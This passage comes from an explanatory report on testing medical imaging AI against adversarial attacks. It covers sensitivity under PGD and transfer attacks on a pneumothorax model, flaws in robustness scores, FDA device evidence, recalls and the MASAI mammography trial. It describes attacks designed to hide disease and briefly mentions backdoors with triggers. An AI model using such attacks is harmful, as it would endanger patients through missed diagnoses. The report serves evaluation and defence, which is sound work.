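After the rejections, 1,200 patients remained, of whom 200 had a pneumothorax. Without any attack, the model correctly cleared 950 of the 1,000 others, a specificity of 95.0% (95% confidence interval 93.5% to 96.2%). The attacker in this threat model only wants to hide disease, so the main results are for sensitivity:

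| Condition | Patients flagged | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, all machines | 180 of 200 | 90.0% (85.1% to 93.4%) | Yes |
| Unaltered, fixed machines | 112 of 120 | 93.3% (87.4% to 96.6%) | Yes |
| Unaltered, portable machines | 68 of 80 | 85.0% (75.6% to 91.2%) | Not shown |
| Random noise | 179 of 200 | 89.5% (84.5% to 93.0%) | Yes |
| Images designed on a public network | 162 of 200 | 81.0% (75.0% to 85.8%) | Not shown |
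| PGD, ignoring the filter | 140 of 200 | 70.0% (63.3% to 75.9%) | No |
| PGD, adapted to the filter | 62 of 200 | 31.0% (25.0% to 37.7%) | No |
| Worst result for each patient | 58 of 200 | 29.0% (23.2% to 35.6%) | No |

"Not shown" means the estimate is above 80% but the interval extends below 80%. The portable machines might be within the tolerance, but 80 patients are too few to tell, so the manufacturer should test more patients before selling the model for bedside use.

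The last row counts a patient as flagged only if the model flagged them on the unaltered image and under all four kinds of alteration. It is the best estimate of what an attacker could do by trying every attack and keeping whichever worked. Averaging over the attacks would give 67.9%, which would make the model look much safer.

The unit of analysis is the patient, not the image. If a report counted three similar X-rays from each of 200 patients as 600 separate cases, its confidence intervals would be much too narrow.

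The report should then describe the failures. Without an attack, the model missed 20 patients, 12 of them on portable machines. The software rejected the X-rays of four other patients and gave no answer, and counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity from 90.0% to 88.2%. If each patient's worst result is counted, the model missed another 122. Most had a small pneumothorax that doctors might only have watched, but nine had a large one that needed draining at once. A hospital that reads every X-ray promptly might accept that risk, but one that uses the model to decide which X-rays a radiologist sees first should not.

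## Does a robustness score predict safe use with patients?

A robustness score does not predict safe use on its own. It measures how often a model gives the right answer on a specific set of test images after they are changed in a specific way. Harm to patients also depends on how often that change happens, who the patients are, where the hospital sets the threshold, how clinicians respond, and what a wrong answer leads to.

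### From test images to patients

Suppose a chest X-ray model's accuracy falls from 90% to 40% when a tester attacks it. Before concluding that the model would harm patients, a hospital would have to establish five more things:

1. **The change happens in practice.** Blur, noise and new scanners are part of ordinary hospital life. Deliberate attacks may not be, since the closest documented case is a security test.
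2. **The test patients resemble the hospital's own.** There is a fair amount of evidence here, and about half of the radiology algorithms in the largest count lost at least 0.05 in performance on outside data.
3. **The errors occur at the threshold the hospital uses.** Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found that some devices on the US market had a high AUC but very low sensitivity or specificity.
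4. **The clinician acts on the wrong answer.** Radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, cite a study of chest X-rays in which strong readers stayed strong with AI help but weak readers did not necessarily improve.
5. **The clinician's error changes what happens to the patient.** Evidence is scarcest here. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for studies that measured results such as deaths, serious illness or readmissions.

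The harm to patients can be smaller than a robustness score suggests, because a model that fails badly under attack may never be attacked. It can also be larger, because a model may resist every attack and still do badly on older patients.

### Twelve more missed cancers

Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 people, of whom 60 have cancer. The model's specificity is 95%, and some change to the images lowers its sensitivity from 80% to 60%.

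| | Sensitivity 80% | Sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 48 | 36 |
| Cancers missed | 12 | 24 |
| Healthy people correctly cleared | 9,443 | 9,443 |
| False alarms | 497 | 497 |
| Accuracy | 94.91% | 94.79% |

The model misses twice as many cancers, but its accuracy falls by only 0.12 percentage points. Twelve extra false alarms would have lowered accuracy by the same amount, although examining 12 healthy people a second time does much less harm than missing 12 cancers. If the same change to the images also raised specificity to 96%, accuracy would rise to 95.78%, and a benchmark that reported only accuracy would show an improvement.

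The 12 extra misses may also harm fewer than 12 patients, because the change may affect only some images and radiologists may find some of the cancers the model misses. Suppose a scanner fault causes the change in one image in 20, at random. The model would then miss 0.6 more cancers per 10,000 people. If radiologists also read every image and found half of those cancers, 0.3 would still be missed, or about one for every 33,000 people screened.

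An attacker could choose to alter only the 60 images that show cancer, and so cause all 12 extra misses. If radiologists never looked at the images the model had cleared, nobody would correct those misses. The same fall of 20 percentage points in sensitivity can therefore mean almost no harm or 12 delayed diagnoses.

### The most robust model depends on the test

A single score can mislead even as a measure of the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 published studies of attacks on chest X-ray models. Each study used only one dataset. Nine tested a single network design, and only five included attacks made without full access to the model. Nine reduced the task to two possible answers, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia.

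Real X-rays often show several diseases at once. Ghamizi and colleagues therefore proposed a score that compares the *k* findings the model ranks highest with the *k* highest-ranked findings in the correct answer:

*k*-accuracy = number of findings on both lists ÷ *k*.

With *k* = 1, only the model's top answer counts. With *k* = 3, the model still gets some credit if the attack pushes the right disease from first place to second.

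They attacked six networks of the same design, each trained on a different collection of X-rays, using 25 steps of PGD and a budget of 1/255. They also tried a "risk-based" attack, which pushes the model towards diseases that rarely occur with its original diagnosis. The table gives each model's score under white-box attack, with the best in each column in bold.

| Training data | NIH images, *k* = 1 | NIH images, *k* = 3 | CheXpert images, *k* = 1 | NIH images, risk-based attack, *k* = 1 |
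|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | **13.8%** | 21.4% | **34.4%** | 2.7% |
| CheXpert | 1.6% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| PadChest | 8.3% | **34.9%** | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| MIMIC | 8.2% | 27.9% | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| RSNA | 8.1% | 21.2% | 5.4% | 0% |
| Several collections combined | 4.8% | 32.1% | 5.6% | **3.0%** |

Three models come first, depending on the score and the attack. A fourth, the RSNA model, comes first on two standard measures of error, even though none of its top answers were right under the risk-based attack. A vendor could truthfully call any of these four models the most robust of the six.

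The experiment is better evidence that rankings are unstable than that any one of them is right. When Ghamizi and colleagues allowed larger changes to the images, the score for *k* = 1 rose from 3.8% to 8.1%. A well-run attack can't do less damage when larger changes are allowed, because it can still make all the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that the attack's 25 steps were too few, which means some of the scores partly reflect a weak attack.

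If an X-ray shows only one disease, the other two places on the correct list for the *k* = 3 score go to diseases the patient doesn't have, and the definition gives no rule for choosing them. Ghamizi and colleagues also conclude that mixing datasets makes models less robust, but the combined model did best for *k* = 3 against attacks designed on other models.

Their risk measure reasonably tries to count some errors as worse than others. They argue that confusing two diseases that often occur together, such as infiltration and atelectasis, does less harm than confusing two that rarely do. But how often two diseases occur together is a poor measure of the medical consequences of confusing them, because it doesn't reliably show whether a doctor would treat them differently.

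### When the correct answer is in doubt

Each of these scores also depends on testers knowing the correct diagnosis. Ghamizi and colleagues point out that radiologists disagree, so one may consider a model's new answer an error while another accepts it.

Later work on the same kind of data supports them. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked a sample of 120 images from each of two large public collections. They disagreed on 24 images from one collection and 23 from the other. In 40 of these 47 cases, one radiologist accepted the collection's label and the other saw no disease or couldn't make it out.

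The number of patients counted as sick in a test can also depend on where the labels come from. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026), the number of positive labels for pleural effusion in one set of 650 X-rays ranged from 92 to 136, depending on the source. When labels vary this much, a difference of a few percentage points between two models' robustness scores may reflect the choice of labels.

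### A success rate without a starting point

Attack papers often report a success rate, the share of altered images that the model gets wrong. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* that this figure is not enough. They ran seven attacks with five budgets on four sets of medical images, using seven networks. They tested each attack both on the network used to design it and on others of the same general type, for a total of 3,500 combinations.

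The success rate was almost unrelated to how much the images had changed, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.05. For attacks transferred between convolutional networks, a sixteenfold increase in the budget raised the average success rate only from 75.5% to 79.0%. Curl and colleagues conclude that testers should also report the size of the change and its effect on image quality.

The advice is sound, because a subtle alteration and an obvious one can have the same success rate, and a radiologist is more likely to notice the obvious one. But the experiment only weakly supports it. The team used networks trained to recognise everyday objects, without training them on the medical tasks. The team also counted every misclassified image as a successful attack, including those the network would have got wrong anyway. A network that guesses among nine types of tissue is wrong 89% of the time even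 without an attack. That probably explains why larger changes made so little difference.

Curl and colleagues' results don't include the models' accuracy on unaltered images. Suppose a model misclassifies 85 of 100 images before an attack, and the same 85 plus five more afterwards. The reported success rate would be 90%, but the attack would have changed only five of the 15 correct answers, or 33%. The results therefore can't show how easily attacks transfer between working diagnostic models.

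### What evidence do devices on the market have?

About 97% of AI devices on the US market got there through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The route does not require a new clinical trial. Several teams have read the FDA's published summaries to find out how companies tested their devices.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues reviewed how 130 devices approved between 2015 and 2020 had been tested. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, 97% had only retrospective tests, which use data collected before the device was in use. For 72%, there was no public report of testing at more than one site. PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities* reports that none of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which collects new data for the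 purpose. Wu and colleagues also studied pneumothorax-detection software and found that testing at one site can hide weaknesses that appear at others, according to the extract in The Living Library.

Li, He and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to read the summaries, which extended the count to more than 1,200 devices (*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, 2026). Lin, Jain and colleagues read 691 of the summaries without a language model (*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). The table compares their findings with those of the other reviews.

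| Review | Devices | Prospective testing | Other findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130, to December 2020 | 3% | 28% publicly reported testing at more than one site |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | 8% | 6 devices had randomised trial data and 3 had patient outcomes |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology, to June 2024 | 5% | 8% tested the device with a human user |
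| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | 6%, including 12 randomised studies | 56% reported a clinical performance study of any kind |
| Li, He and colleagues | 1,227, to July 2025 | About 10% | Testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. 27% tested the device with a human user |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357, to December 2025 | 2.5% linked to a registered trial | 3 devices had patient outcomes |

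The clearest improvement is in testing at more than one site, which affects whether the test patients are representative. Prospective testing remained near 10% throughout the period Li, He and colleagues studied. The true figure may be a little lower, because people who checked a sample found that about one in five of the devices GPT-4.1 had labelled as prospectively tested were not.

The summaries are also incomplete. They average 11 pages, while a full application often runs to hundreds, so these reviews may have missed tests that companies did. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they would have missed trials that no summary linked to, including many that began after a device went on sale. Their figures are therefore probably too low.

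AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports a call for companies to run prospective studies of at least 500 patients before clearance and trials of 2,000 or more afterwards. That could be enough for a common condition, but at the cancer rate in the screening example, only 12 of 2,000 people would have cancer. A model with 80% sensitivity would find about ten of them and one with 60% sensitivity about seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

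### Do recalls reveal fragile models?

If poor testing led to unsafe devices, we might expect those devices to be recalled more often. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. Among 950 devices, they found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices, and 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

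A later analysis, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. It covered 903 devices, and companies had recalled 43 of them. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% for those with one. After adjusting for other differences, the estimated chance of recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. For devices whose summaries were unclear about whether there had been a study, the estimated risk was 39% higher than for devices with one. The uncertainty range for that estimate ran from 16% lower to more than three times as high, so the data are compatible with no difference.

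Hardware may be one reason. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, compared with 2.1% of software-only products. Ren and colleagues adjusted for this difference, but Lee, Kramer and colleagues did not list it among their adjustments.

Many recalls are also unrelated to a model's predictions. Lin and colleagues list the reasons for recalling 40 devices, which include a short battery life, a faulty lock and software that might flip scans or show them under the wrong patient's name. At least one recall concerned low sensitivity, and none concerned an attack. A company can recall a device only for a fault that somebody has noticed, so a low recall rate is weak evidence that a model is robust.

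### A trial with 106,000 women

The strongest evidence about real use comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 105,915 women. In one group, AI determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them find suspicious areas. In the other, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

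| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial did not show a reduction. It did show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, because even an 18% increase is below the 20% that the researchers had decided in advance to accept.

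The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Applied to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the rates give about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Combined with the sensitivities, these counts imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI-supported screening found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared later. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and would have surfaced after the study period, or never. Finding them early could help some women and lead to unnecessary treatment for others. The results published in January 2026 do not include deaths.

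Even so, the trial covers steps that a benchmark leaves out. The women were ordinary screening patients, the software ran at a working threshold, and radiologists made decisions with its help. The results reflect the whole screening process, including any model errors that radiologists caught or were misled by.

The trial was not designed to test robustness, and none of the outcomes in this analysis involved altered images, simulated faults or a comparison between scanners. The closest it came was a comparison of patient groups, in which the gain in sensitivity was consistent across ages and breast densities. That is evidence of one kind of robustness, in which the benefit of AI support holds across types of patient. The gain did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

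The trial also tested only one product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). It is good evidence for using that version in a similar screening programme, but much weaker evidence for using another company's software or for clinics where nobody checks the model's output.

### Failures a trial would miss

Benchmarks are useful alongside trials because they can test for failures so rare that even a very large trial may not include one. If a fault affects one examination in 100,000, there is only a 41% chance that it would occur even once among the 53,043 women in the AI group. A tester can reproduce the same fault on 1,000 images and measure how the model responds.

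Failures in a small group of patients can also go unnoticed in a trial's totals. Suppose 5% of the women in the AI group had mammograms on a type of machine that the model handled badly, and this doubled their interval cancers from four to eight. The AI group's total would rise from 82 to 86, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. A benchmark with several hundred cancers imaged on that machine could reveal the problem.

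Deliberate attacks are even harder to detect in a trial, because a backdoor, for example, does nothing until somebody uses its trigger. Researchers also can't ethically alter patients' scans to see whether doctors miss a cancer, but they can test the model on altered copies and test radiologists on old cases whose outcomes are known.

Trials are also slow. The Swedish trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and its interval cancer results came out in January 2026. A company may update its software several times in such a period, but a hospital can rerun a benchmark on each version. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union* describes clinical validation as expensive and difficult to plan. It also notes that most validation uses data similar to the training data. Tests on changed images or other hospitals' patients can help fill that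 gap.

This reply justifies running benchmarks, but a good result shows only that a model doesn't have the particular problem tested, not that patients benefit. A bad result can be reason enough to hold a device back. Suppose a model misses half of all large pneumothoraces on slightly blurred images, and a hospital's portable machines often produce such images. The hospital doesn't need a trial to know that it has a problem.

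A trial can replace a benchmark for conditions that arose often enough in it to affect the results. For ordinary mammograms in Swedish screening, the measured number of interval cancers is a better guide than any score on artificially blurred images. A trial can't replace attack tests, or a check on a hospital's own scanners if the trial used different ones. After an update, the hospital would also need evidence that the new version performs at least as well as the one in the trial.
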